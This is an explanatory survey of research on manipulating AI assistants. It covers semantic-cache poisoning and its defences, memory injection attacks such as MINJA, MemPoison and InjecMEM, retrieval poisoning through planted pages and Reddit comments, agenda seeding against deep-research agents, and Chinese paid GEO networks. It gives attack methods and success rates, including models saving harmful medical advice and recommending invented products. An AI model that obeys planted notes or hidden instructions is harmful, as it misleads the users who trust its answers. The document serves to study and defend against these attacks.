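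The attacker's query has to arrive before the cache holds a good answer to the question. Otherwise the crafted query will probably match the good answer, and the attacker will receive that instead. Popular questions should therefore be hard to poison until their entries expire. The first query after an entry expires determines the answer stored for later users. With the 60-second lifetime in Microsoft's sample configuration, an attacker would have to be first again every minute, so sending many queries could help keep a false answer in place even though one query is enough to plant it. Honest users can't replace the false answer while it is cached, because a question that matches it produces no new answer to store. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could get in ahead of other users. They had a model answer each crafted query and put the results into the cache themselves.

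Caches also serve wrong answers when nobody is attacking them. The same researchers replayed 63,796 real prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and found that only 15.8% of the matches at the 0.90 threshold paired questions that could properly share an answer. When a cached reply looks strange, a loose threshold is probably a more likely cause than a coordinated campaign.

### Telling a planted answer from a paraphrase

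Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because a crafted query can score higher than an honest paraphrase. *Similarity Is Not Validity* proposes a different test, based on what a crafted query has to contain. One part repeats the victim's question, so that the cache will match it. Another part pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The victim's question has nothing like the second part, so cutting it out should make the two queries more alike. If k is the stored query, q is the new one and E(x) is the embedding of a text x, the Deletion Gain is

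DG(k, q) = max over s of cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q)),

where s runs over shortened versions of k. For the question about Samuel Blackwell, the best shortened version is the one without the year. It scores 0.99594 against the new question, while the full stored query scores 0.97411. The gain is 0.02183, well above the cut-off of about 0.003 that the researchers had set. For the question about John Adams's wife, every deletion makes the match worse, and the best result is a gain of −0.00109.

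On its own, the test would wrongly flag some polite questions. Cutting "Please tell me" from a harmless question about the longest English word gives a gain of 0.04754, more than twice that of the poisoned query. The defence therefore also checks whether the deleted words affected the stored answer, for example by appearing in it. The planted year appears in its stored answer, but "Please tell me" does not. The cache rejects a match only if it fails both tests, and the model then answers the question afresh. After a false alarm, the operator has to generate one extra answer, but the user is not harmed.

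The researchers set the cut-offs so that the defence would reject about 5% of good matches. With those cut-offs, it blocked between 82.0% and 98.2% of the poisoned entries, depending on the type of attack. They also tested LaCache, a rival defence, on the same entries. The table shows the share of all poisoned entries that would still have delivered the planted answer.

| Type of crafted query | No defence | Deletion Gain with the answer check | LaCache |
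|---|---|---|---|
| A short, natural question reworded to steer the model to a wrong answer | 30.0% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| A question with a wrong answer attached | 80.2% | 2.6% | 44.9% |
| An unrelated command, disguised with a computer-generated string | 91.6% | 1.4% | 0% |

The first type was the hardest to detect, and the defence blocked only 82.0% of it. The attack's success rate still fell to 0.6%, because hardly any of the entries that got through contained the planted answer. Steering words hidden well enough to escape detection are usually too weak to steer the model. Attackers who knew the victim's exact wording and tuned their queries against the defence succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 58.7% with no defence.

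Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *LaCache* that an attacker can write any query but cannot control how the model would answer the victim's honest question. Their cache therefore compares answers as well as queries. When a new question matches a stored one, a model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and the cache serves the stored answer only if its first 20 tokens are similar.

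In Liang and colleagues' main tests, between 79% and 95% of the successfully planted answers reached the victim without the defence, and at most 4% did with it. The default setup kept 93% of the good matches. The results in the table are much worse because the planted answers were different. Liang and colleagues mostly tested answers that differ sharply from the right one, such as adverts, refusals and malicious instructions. The attacks in the first two rows plant a wrong name or date in an otherwise normal sentence, and 20 tokens of such a sentence can look very much like the truth. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover such subtle misinformation. A group planting a false claim about a company would probably use this kind of answer, so the less favourable figures in the table are the better guide for that case.

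An attacker can also get the model to give the correct answer first and add the planted material afterward, which worked 17% of the time against LaCache. The planted material often contradicted the correct answer.

Deletion Gain is also faster than LaCache. The cache can prepare the shortened versions when it stores a query, so the check adds about a tenth of a millisecond at most. LaCache needs part of a new answer for every match, which took 50 to 109 milliseconds. But Deletion Gain can only find steering words that the cache has stored. Some services match queries on only the last message of a conversation, so an attacker could avoid detection there by putting the steering words in an earlier message.

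Both teams worked with models and caches that they ran themselves. Earlier researchers had poisoned commercial caching services, according to *Similarity Is Not Validity*, so the weakness exists outside the laboratory. None of these experiments shows whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini ever serves one member of the public an answer written for another. If each customer has a separate cache, attackers can mislead only the people who share a cache with them. Separate caches produce fewer matches, however, because each one has to build up its own stored answers to common questions.

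### Planting notes in a shared memory

A cache repeats an old answer word for word, while an assistant with a memory uses stored material to write a new one. A planted note therefore has to get into the memory, be retrieved at the right moment and influence the new answer.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested memory injection on agents, assistants that carry out tasks such as shopping or looking up medical records. Each agent stored past tasks and its reasoning in a memory shared by all users, and consulted the three to five most similar past tasks for each new one. The attacker could only send requests, and wanted the agent to swap one item for another whenever a certain term came up, such as fetching a different patient's record or buying a different product.

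The attack, called MINJA, begins with ordinary requests that include an invented reason for the swap. The attacker then resends them, including less of the reason each time. The agent keeps making the swap because it now consults its own records of having made it. The store ends up holding normal-looking requests paired with the attacker's reasoning. The agent produced the intended reasoning for 98.2% of the attack requests. Later requests from other users led to the swap 76.8% of the time on average. The rate was lowest for patient records, at 57.0%, and highest, at 98.9%, for a shopping agent running GPT-4o, which is the case closest to what a company promoting its product would want.

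This attack needed more than one record. The attacker used 10 or 15 different requests for each target, each in several versions, because the agent learns from a handful of examples at a time and the attacker wants to supply most of them. Honest use sometimes diluted the attack. When the number of other people's requests rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on patient records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but on the shopping agent it fell only from 98.9% to 97.8%. Dong and colleagues suggest that requests about patients are short and similar, so honest ones easily replace planted ones among the examples. As with ratings, honest activity helps only when it is on the same subject as the attack.

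The agents started with four records or none in memory, while a shared memory in real use could hold thousands. Dong and colleagues also overstate how common shared memory is. They cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of users sharing their saved memories, but that setting controls whether OpenAI may train on a user's chats.

Many newer memory systems use a language model to pick out what seems worth keeping from a conversation and rewrite it as short notes, rather than storing the whole conversation. *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and Yang, 2026) tested MINJA against three such systems, and the attack's success rate fell to between 1% and 26%. The systems discarded parts of the planted reasoning or split it into separate notes that no longer worked together.

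Their own attack, MemPoison, gets through this process with one message. It ties the planted content to a short invented string that looks like a name, because models tend to keep names unchanged when they rewrite text. With 2,000 ordinary notes already in memory, a single planted note controlled between 77% and 95% of the answers to questions containing the string. Extra copies could have added little, since even among 8,000 ordinary notes, two planted ones were enough for the system to retrieve one of them every time.

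The invented string is also the attack's main weakness as a way of influencing the public. The researchers designed the note to have no effect without the string, and people asking about mortgages won't type a meaningless name. The attacker would have to hide the string in a web page or email that the victim asks the assistant to read. When the researchers stored the planted content without any string, the memory nearly always kept it, but it affected none of the test answers. The test questions were presumably about other subjects, so we still don't know how a plain note about a brand would affect answers to questions about that brand.

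*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that case. Its planted message is full of words on a broad subject, such as health or finance, so that an ordinary question on the subject will retrieve it. The message also contains a computer-generated string that pushes the model to give one fixed reply. On a system called MemoryOS, a little under half of the questions on the subject retrieved the planted message. The model gave the fixed reply in 76.6% of those cases, or 35.6% of all questions on the subject. On another system, MemGPT, the overall figure was 18.1%. Plainly worded instructions in place of the string never worked.

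The planted message also came up less often as people kept talking to the assistant. It came up for 61.4% of first questions on the subject after the attack, but for only 35.4% over the first 50 questions.

| Attack | What the attacker sends | What the later question must contain | Success | What the attack depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 10 to 15 requests, each in several versions | A chosen term, such as a product | 76.8% on average | One store for all users, holding full records |
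| MemPoison | One message | An invented string | 77% to 95% | A way to get the string into the victim's conversation |
| InjecMEM | One message | Any question on a chosen subject | 18.1% or 35.6%, depending on the system | The model's weights, and a memory that keeps the original text |

InjecMEM can't be used against many models because the attacker needs a model's weights to compute the string, and the weights of GPT and Claude models are not public. A string computed for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights had no effect on the versions with 3 billion and 14 billion, although computing it on two sizes at once helped. MemPoison doesn't need the weights of the model that writes the answers, and it worked on agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

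### Who decides what to remember

Wang, Chen and Yang also attacked Hermes Agent, a popular open-source assistant, through its normal chat window. They presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference, then asked medical questions in a new session. The attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models they tried, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4, and 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6.

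Claude Opus 4.6 had done much worse in the main experiments, where 88% of the attacks succeeded. In those experiments, separate software wrote the notes and Claude only read them. In Hermes, Claude also decided what to save, and it mostly rejected the harmful advice. A model seems to be better at refusing to save a suspicious note than at disregarding one already in its memory, so checks probably help most when a note is being saved. But harmful medical advice is easy to recognise, and a model has much less reason to refuse a note saying that a certain accounting program is reliable.

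Filters work less well. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious requests. An instruction written specifically for the medical attack caught 131 of 135 planted requests about patients, but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. A general instruction to flag anything risky caught 53 of the 135 shopping requests, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests about patients. When every note and question was reworded, MemPoison still succeeded at least 77% of the time, with the rate depending on which model did the rewording. Discarding notes with unusual wording reduced its success rate to 40% at the strictest setting, but the assistant then got noticeably more ordinary questions wrong.

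Giving each user a separate memory is a simpler remedy, and it blocks MINJA's direct route because the attacker's requests are then stored only in the attacker's own memory. Dong and colleagues point out that attackers could take over other people's accounts, but stealing an account for every victim is far more work than sending 15 requests to a shared store. They also note that limiting each person's requests would not stop several attackers who share the work.

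Workplace assistants are meant to share notes among users, so they cannot separate users completely. Wang, Chen and Yang name Claude Tag, the Slack assistant, as an example but did not test it. In the Hermes experiment, the planted note and the later questions went through the same user's chat. Together, the three studies show that planted notes can steer models, but none shows one person changing another's answers in a commercial product.

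### Getting users to plant the note themselves

Even when users have separate memories, an attacker can still try to get the victim's own assistant to save the note. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying this with links that, when someone follows them, tell that person's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. It found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies and called the practice "AI recommendation poisoning". The company writes the request once, and each person who follows the link submits it from a legitimate account, probably without noticing. The iXiala script similarly made website visitors send searches without their knowledge.

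One note in a shared store could reach every user, but when each user has a separate memory, each click affects only one person. A company that wants to influence 10,000 people's assistants therefore needs 10,000 people to follow the link. A busy website can get that many clicks without fake accounts.

Microsoft's count of prompts shows that companies are trying this, but not how many assistants saved the note or changed their recommendations afterwards. The laboratory results don't settle it either. Plain instructions failed completely in the experiments by Tian and colleagues, but those attacks had to make the model give one exact reply. A company would be satisfied if its name came up somewhat more often when people ask what to buy, which is much easier to achieve. To test this, a researcher would only need to open two new accounts, follow the link from one of them, and ask both the same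 shopping questions many times.

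## Planting content for assistants to retrieve

A company or political group can also influence an assistant's answers by publishing something for it to find, without getting anyone to click a link. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain claimed in an article on his personal website to be the top hot-dog-eating technology journalist. He made up a championship in South Dakota and some of his rivals. The article took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), and within a day Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Claude did not.

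Germain had picked a data void, a subject that presumably nobody had written about, so nothing contradicted the article. Gizmodo later found that Google had stopped naming Germain and that ChatGPT seemed to have stopped too. Google's AI Overview instead mentioned fabricated blog posts about a hot-dog-eating reporter, so publicity about the hoax may have filled the void, although the companies may also have intervened. The test provides little evidence about questions such as which antivirus program to buy, where thousands of pages compete.

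Planted text has to get through four steps to reach an answer. A search engine has to index the page, meaning add it to its records. The assistant's searches have to return the page. The assistant then has to select the planted passage from everything it retrieved, and the model has to repeat the claim. The first two steps determine exposure, which is whether the planted text reaches the assistant at all. The last two determine whether an exposed assistant mentions the planted name:

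Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention | exposure].

If the assistant retrieves the planted text for 60% of questions and mentions the name in half of those answers, the name appears in 30% of all answers.

This equation works for an invented name, which an assistant would not otherwise produce. An assistant may name a real brand without seeing the planted text, so a second term is needed:

Pr[no exposure] × Pr[mention | no exposure].

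The effect of a campaign for a real brand is therefore how much it raises the brand's naming rate (the share of answers that mention the brand) above what the rate would have been without the campaign.

### Studies that took retrieval for granted

Early laboratory studies mostly measured what happens after a system is exposed to planted text. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) attacked systems that answer from a fixed collection of documents. They wrote each planted text in two parts. One part made the text's embedding similar to the question's, so that the system would retrieve it, and the other led the model to the attacker's answer. With five planted texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million texts, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions in one test set.

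Five planted texts among millions can be enough because the model receives only the few texts that the system retrieves. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved texts include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the question and can add documents to the collection. Adding documents is plausible for a collection built from Wikipedia, for which they cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of documents. It is much harder for a company's private files, where the attacker would probably need an insider.

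Research on marketing also assumed that a page had already been retrieved. *GEO* (2023), which introduced the term generative engine optimisation, found that changes such as adding citations, quotations and statistics could raise a source's visibility in generated answers by up to 40%. But the test supplied the competing sources in advance, so a rewritten page did not have to rank in search results to be included. Most research on the subject still supplies the sources in advance, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026).

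In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) tested live products. They published pages for fictitious cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between these and real cameras from brands such as Nikon. When a page contained a hidden instruction to recommend its camera, the recommendation rate rose from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%. The researchers call this a preference manipulation attack.

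They also found that sellers could end up in a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller gained by attacking, whatever the others did, but when they all attacked, the assistant recommended each of them less often than if none had.

The new camera pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find, so the team told the assistant to look on their site. In a separate test, they used two of their laboratory's existing pages, both of which ranked in the top five results for the laboratory's web address. They added a footnote to one page claiming it was the only reliable source about the laboratory, and GPT-4o and the AI search engine Perplexity repeated the claim. These pages would also have had few competitors on that subject. Microsoft added protections after the team reported the attacks in March 2024, so the camera figures may not apply to its current products.

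Newer assistants still respond to persuasive rewriting. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published pages for 80 fictional brands, with six versions of one product for each brand. The versions had the same specifications and differed only in their descriptions, reviews and prices, with all prices within 0.2% of a base price. Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT (running GPT-6) then opened the pages and ranked them. A version written with a method called CORE came first for 66% to 76% of the brands, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

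CORE had an advantage because its developers' software had used earlier ChatGPT rankings to improve the text. Reversing the order of the links raised the share of brands for which ChatGPT ranked CORE's version first from 73.8% to 93.8%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same descriptions and reviews as plain text, usually ranked CORE's version last, so text that works on one assistant may backfire on another.

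Kong and colleagues also tested the older technique of adding statistics. Their automated check found that all 80 of the resulting descriptions contained numbers that the product specifications did not support. The pages were live, but the team gave the assistants the addresses, so the experiment did not test whether a search would find the pages.

### Adding a comment to a page that already ranks

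An attacker can add text to a page that assistants already retrieve instead of trying to get a new page to rank. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested this on deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. They used three open systems (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) with GPT-4o-mini as the model. Their 176 questions covered 11 topics, including Mexican restaurants near Austin, antivirus software, cryptocurrencies and how to cancel Xfinity internet service.

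They first measured how often the same pages came up for related questions. If Q is a set of related questions and R(q) is the set of pages an agent retrieves for question q, the recurrence score of a page u is

ρ(u) = (number of questions q in Q for which u is in R(q)) / (number of questions in Q).

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, so the video scored 1. The score measures only retrieval, since an agent can retrieve a page and still leave the planted passage out of its answer.

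User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions. Questions about weight-loss supplements returned almost no such pages, perhaps because health authorities' websites dominate those results.

For each agent and topic, the team then chose the user-generated page that had come up most often. Whenever a search returned that page, their software added about 13 words to its extract in the search results, promoting an invented product or service. One addition recommended Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist. The software changed only what the agent received, so the team published nothing false on the live web.

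Zhang and colleagues describe 38% to 51% in their abstract as the share of reports that cited the planted text, but in their introduction as the share that mentioned the invented name when the search had returned the altered extract. The detailed results support the introduction. The name appeared in 22% to 37% of all reports (first row of the table). Each cell gives exposure × mentions given exposure = mentions in all reports, with small differences due to rounding.

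| Where the team added text | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search extract of one page | 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7% | 76.2% × 48.6% = 37.1% | 57.4% × 37.8% = 21.7% |
| Search extracts of three pages | 66.1% × 61.9% = 40.9% | 87.5% × 52.4% = 45.8% | 78.7% × 41.7% = 32.8% |
| Search extracts across a whole subreddit or forum section | 66.7% × 61.0% = 40.7% | 90.3% × 56.9% = 51.4% | 86.4% × 23.1% = 20.0% |
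| Full text of three Reddit threads | 35.7% × 52.5% = 18.8% | 75.6% × 40.6% = 30.7% | 61.7% × 29.7% = 18.3% |

The share of reports that cited the altered page was 60.6% for Co-STORM, 55.2% for STORM and 34.4% for OmniThink. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the abstract's mistake of giving 38% to 51% as the citation rate. The abstract also gives 30% to 53% for poisoning an entire subreddit, but that range matches the test with three full threads. It too counts only reports where the planted text had reached the agent.

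Poisoning three pages instead of one increased mentions in all three systems. Extending the attack to a whole subreddit or forum section increased mentions further in STORM, made almost no difference in Co-STORM, and left OmniThink slightly below its result for one page. Once an attacker has reached the few pages that the systems retrieve repeatedly, more comments elsewhere may add little. On the Xfinity questions, a one-sentence comment of about 20 words worked about as well on Co-STORM and STORM as a passage of 131 words, though eight words were usually too few.

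The figure of 13 words makes the attack look easier than it would be in practice. A typical extract contains only about 25 words, so the addition made up roughly a third of what the agent read from that page. A Reddit commenter also cannot choose which part of a thread a search engine displays. The test with full threads avoids this problem. The team added about 130 words to the end of threads with a median length of about 1,000 words, and the invented name still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports. A comment nearer the top might have been more effective.

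Other parts of the set-up favoured the attacker. The team chose its target pages from the agents' own search records, whereas an outsider would have to guess them from ordinary searches. The model that wrote the planted passages had seen 80% of the test questions. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so a current model might be less likely to accept an unfamiliar recommendation. These results show that the attack can work, but not how often it would succeed against today's ChatGPT or Gemini.

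Results also varied by subject. STORM named a fake roadside assistance company in every report where the planted text had reached it, but never named a fake cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unknown roadside company fits naturally into a discussion of alternatives to AAA, the American motoring club, while an unknown currency arouses more suspicion. With only 11 to 33 questions per topic, such differences could partly be due to chance.

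### Fake supplements and commercial agents

After Zhang and colleagues released a draft, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements acknowledged that people were already trying to manipulate assistants there. The team then adapted 460 questions from related communities and tried to get Co-STORM to recommend a compound that does not exist. The planted text reached Co-STORM for 99 questions, and 46 reports (10% of all 460) named the compound.

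That is a third of Co-STORM's rate in the main test, almost entirely because exposure fell from 60.6% to 21.5%. The supplement questions asked about many different compounds, so a single page came up less often, which offered some protection. Co-STORM still named the compound 46.5% of the time when the text reached it, compared with 50.6% in the main test, so it was hardly any better at rejecting the false claim.

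Zhang and colleagues did not run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's deep-research agents because they could not alter the search results inside those products and considered it unethical to publish false recommendations on the live web. Publishing harmless invented markers instead might avoid the ethical problem. The researchers could only count the sources cited in the finished reports. For the same 176 questions, 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations led to user-generated content, including 19 to one video about cancelling Xfinity, compared with three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations.

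This attack therefore appears to have more opportunities on Gemini than on OpenAI's product. But an agent can read a page without citing it, so OpenAI's low figure does not rule out influence from Reddit. The experiment did not test whether real moderators would remove the planted comments before a search engine indexed them.

### Changing what the agent compares

Getting an assistant to mention a product is easier than getting it to rank the product first. Luo and colleagues tested the harder goal in a simulated web with 20 categories of consumer product, such as portable power stations. Each category had five invented models with fixed scores on four ordinary criteria. The attacker could publish three pages to try to make an agent choose the third-best model.

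Direct promotion mostly failed. The agents read the attacker's pages in every run and nearly always cited them, but they never chose the promoted product when each category had 18 ordinary pages, and chose it in 6% of runs when each had six. When the attacker's pages also included a sentence telling AI assistants to choose the product, the rates were 5% with 18 ordinary pages and 1% with six. The ordinary reviews contradicted the advertising, and the agents usually followed the reviews.

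The more effective method, which Luo and colleagues call agenda seeding, changes the criteria for the comparison. One planted page was a buying guide that agreed with the ordinary reviews but also introduced an invented measure, such as the "Transient Load Stability Index" for power stations. The guide described the measure as important and often overlooked, and didn't mention the attacker's product. The other two pages explained the measure and reported that the product was far ahead on it. The agents then chose the product in 16% of runs with 18 ordinary pages per category and 28% with six. Without an attack, they had picked the best product every time.

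In most runs, the agent searched for the invented measure on its own. These follow-up searches seem to help the attack. In tests of two of the three models with 18 ordinary pages, limiting the agent to one round of searching cut the attack's success rate from 12.5% to 6.2%. The attack still worked without the buying guide. The two remaining pages succeeded in 10.0% of runs with 18 ordinary pages (down from 12.5%) and 18.8% with six (down from 27.5%), and both declines could be due to chance. A general search could find these pages directly, especially when they competed with fewer ordinary pages.

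With six ordinary pages per category, Qwen3.8-Flash chose the attacker's product in 47.5% of runs, Kimi-K3 in 30.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 7.5%. DeepSeek discussed the invented measure in all its reports, but the measure seldom determined its ranking, so a mention alone would be poor evidence that this attack had worked.

The simulated web contained only a few hundred pages, ranked by a simple keyword search, so the attacker's pages reached the agent in at least 99% of runs. If they had reached it in only 20% of runs and everything else had stayed the same, a 28% success rate would have fallen to about 6%. Luo and colleagues present their results as evidence that the attack is feasible, not as an estimate of how often it would work on a commercial product.

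### Old copies of changed pages

Removing planted text from a web page may not immediately remove it from answers. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested whether assistants keep copies of pages and reuse them for other people. They put several secret codes on pages they controlled, used one account to ask for one code, and then used another account to ask for a different one. If the second answer was correct but their server had received no new request, the assistant must have used a stored copy of the page. It couldn't have repeated the first answer, as a semantic cache would, because that answer gave a different code.

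The services that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sell to developers shared copies of fetched pages between accounts in every completed trial. The ChatGPT and Claude apps did so in all three trials, and xAI's Grok app did in two of three. Gemini's app fetched the page again for the second account. After the researchers changed a page, OpenAI's answers began to reflect the new version after about 30 minutes, but Anthropic and xAI could give outdated answers for a day or more. Even after OpenAI had fetched the new version, about 60% of its follow-up answers were still outdated.

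The study did not test planted content, but assistants would presumably keep using old copies of pages that contained it. If an assistant fetched a Reddit thread while a false comment was there, the comment could still affect other users' answers after a moderator deleted it. Likewise, a copy fetched before the comment was posted would delay its effect. Asking about a page repeatedly did not make the services keep the old copy for longer, so a group probably couldn't preserve a deleted comment by sending many queries. However, all these questions included the page's address, and an assistant that finds the page through an ordinary search may behave differently.

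### What the defences cost

The simplest defence against planted comments is to ignore user-generated content. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites that host it, including Reddit and Wikipedia, the number of pages Co-STORM retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The average quality score that another model gave its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Such a small drop hardly supports the abstract's claim that blocking these sites degrades reports. But the researchers point out that such scores mostly reflect how well the model writes, so they might not reflect the loss of first-hand advice about a restaurant or a cancelled subscription. Blocking these sites would also not have stopped Germain, who used a personal website.

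Filtering the retrieved text is harder because planted recommendations look normal. One common filter measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text. It can catch the garbled strings that some attacks use, but here the altered extracts were more fluent than the ordinary ones, so it would tend to discard genuine comments and keep the planted ones. Using a language model to check every user-generated extract would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, and checking every page would add 33% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues calculated these increases but did not measure how many planted extracts such a check would catch.

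They also tried to detect the attack in the finished reports. On a similarity scale where 1 means nearly identical in meaning, poisoned reports scored 0.86 to 0.89 against clean reports on the same question. Clean reports on different questions within the same topic scored 0.72 to 0.80 against one another. Because those questions differed, the comparison may make the poisoned reports look harder to detect than they are. Still, one added recommendation changes little in a long report, and an operator normally has no clean version to compare it with.

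Luo and colleagues tested four defences against agenda seeding. The table combines their results for Qwen and DeepSeek.

| Defence | Attacker's product chosen under attack | Best product chosen without an attack | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% | None |
| Discard pages that give instructions to an AI | 20.0% | 100% | About 69% more text for models to process |
| Drop follow-up searches that stray from the question | 20.0% | 100% | Drops about 9% of normal follow-up searches |
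| Tell the agent to cross-check sources and distrust poorly supported claims | 8.8% | 86.2% | The agent sometimes recommends nothing |
| Label evidence found by following up a single site's idea | 15.0% | 100% | A second planted site largely defeats it |

The first filter stopped the attack that gave the agent explicit instructions, cutting its success rate from 3.1% to zero. It could not detect agenda seeding, because those pages only made claims about products. Restricting follow-up searches reduced searches for the invented measure, but the first round of searches often returned pages about it.

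Telling the agent to be suspicious worked best against the attack, but it lowered the share of runs in which agents under attack chose the best product from 73.1% to 66.2%, mainly because they more often declined to choose. That may be a reasonable trade-off for medical advice, where a confident wrong answer can do serious harm, but it is harder to justify for someone shopping for a power station.

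The labels in the last row, which Luo and colleagues call provenance tags, record what led the agent to search for an idea. If only one site has mentioned the invented measure, pages the agent finds by searching for that measure do not count as independent support. The tags preserved the agents' performance when there was no attack. But they took effect in only 21.2% of the attacked runs, and when the attacker introduced the measure on two sites, they reduced the attack's success only from 18.8% to 17.5%. A paid publishing network, like those on Chinese platforms, could easily provide the second site.

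## Commercial networks that publish for AI assistants

On 15 March 2026 the annual consumer-rights programme of China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, showed how fake reviews could lead chatbots to recommend a product that does not exist. At CCTV's request, someone in the business invented a wristband called the Apollo-9, claimed it had "quantum entanglement sensing", and used software sold openly on a Chinese shopping site to publish reviews by fictional customers and experts. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), a popular chatbot was recommending the wristband within hours, and several assistants were recommending it three days later. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that more than ten fake articles were published and that two assistants recommended the wristband.

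The name Apollo-9 was a data void, like Thomas Germain's hot-dog championship. But an assistant that recommends wristbands has many real ones to choose from, so the Apollo-9 demonstration was a harder test than Germain's. It was still staged, and it is hard to check because press accounts such as The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) do not name the chatbot.

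Chinese agencies sell this kind of generative engine optimisation (GEO) openly. China Media Project cites prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months. One seller told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform. National Business Daily's *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？* (2026), based on interviews with nine vendors, reports that dishonest vendors fill small websites and personal accounts with articles that cost about a dozen to several dozen yuan each.

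An industry association official told Beijing Youth Daily for *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) that many buyers are small or new brands that cannot afford to advertise on the big platforms. To show that they have delivered, vendors ask an assistant about the product before the campaign, when the brand is missing from the answer, and again afterwards, when it appears. Answers vary from one run to the next, so a vendor who asks often enough may find one that names the brand even if the campaign had no effect.

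CGTN (2026), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, reported that companies can pay to make "almost any product" appear prominently in AI answers. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one network from the accounts that publish its articles to the AI answers that cite them, and found its service much less dependable than CGTN's report suggests.

### How the researchers found the network

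The team, from the University of California, Los Angeles and Georgia Tech, began by ordering two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor. The articles appeared on two accounts, one on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts written articles, and one on 360kuai, a content platform run by the search company Qihoo 360. These were the only accounts the team knew for certain to be publishing paid articles.

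Every such article has to name its client, so the researchers used client names to find more accounts. They used a language model to pick out likely client names from the titles on the two accounts. They kept specific names that the articles were promoting and that ordinary writers rarely mention, then searched the platforms for them. Each search turned up more accounts, whose titles supplied more names. The team also searched Baijiahao, the search company Baidu's self-publishing platform.

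An account that praises a niche brand may belong to a happy customer, so the researchers looked for signs of coordination. They counted an account as part of the network if it had posted since the start of 2025 and met at least one of three conditions: it promoted two or more clients, it used a title identical or very similar to one from another account writing about the same client, or it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

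The search found 3,755 accounts. The team collected articles from about half of them, set aside 31 genuine news outlets that carry sponsored articles, and analysed the other 1,985 accounts. It classed 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion.

That total is an estimate, because only 11% of the articles name a known client in the title and software classified most of the rest by their wording. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with 89% of the labels. The total also includes the output of 345 accounts that mainly publish car makers' press releases, a milder kind of promotion than an invented ranking. But the team estimates that it found only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts that this kind of search could reach.

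The accuracy figure for the rule for accepting accounts is weak evidence that the rule works. A person reviewed 72 accounts and judged that 65 belonged to the network. The rule accepted 60 of those 65 and 5 of the 7 ordinary accounts, so about 92% of the accounts it accepted belonged to the network. Accepting all 72 would have given 90%. The sample is too small to show whether the rule reliably excludes ordinary bloggers.

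The timing of the posts is better evidence of coordination. When a Bilibili account posted about a typical niche client, another account posted about the same client in the same week 61.5% of the time, compared with 29.4% when the researchers randomly shifted each account's posts in time. This test is partly circular, because posting close together was one way to qualify for the network, but the pattern held when the researchers removed the accounts that had qualified only in that way. They also found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that repeatedly published the same titles, typically 32 minutes apart, which independent bloggers would be unlikely to do.

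None of this identifies an owner. The accounts advertise several GEO vendors as well as ordinary products, so multiple agencies may rent space on them.

### Accounts with almost no readers

The median network account on Bilibili has 9 followers. Many accounts have names that sound like news outlets or experts, and they mix their paid articles with reposted news to look like industry news feeds. One account with 3 followers had published 915 promotional articles for 44 clients since March 2024. Metaso, a Chinese AI search engine, cited this account in answer to a question about private hospitals. On Baijiahao, by contrast, the median network account has thousands of followers.

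Most of the accounts seem to have existed only to publish promotional articles. On Bilibili, excluding the car accounts, 68% started with a promotional article, and 96% published one within 90 days. The network grew by adding accounts. The number of active accounts rose from 349 in 2024 to 850 in 2025, while the average output per account rose only from 54 to 62 promotional articles a year. The real growth may have been smaller, because the team could not see accounts that had disappeared before it looked.

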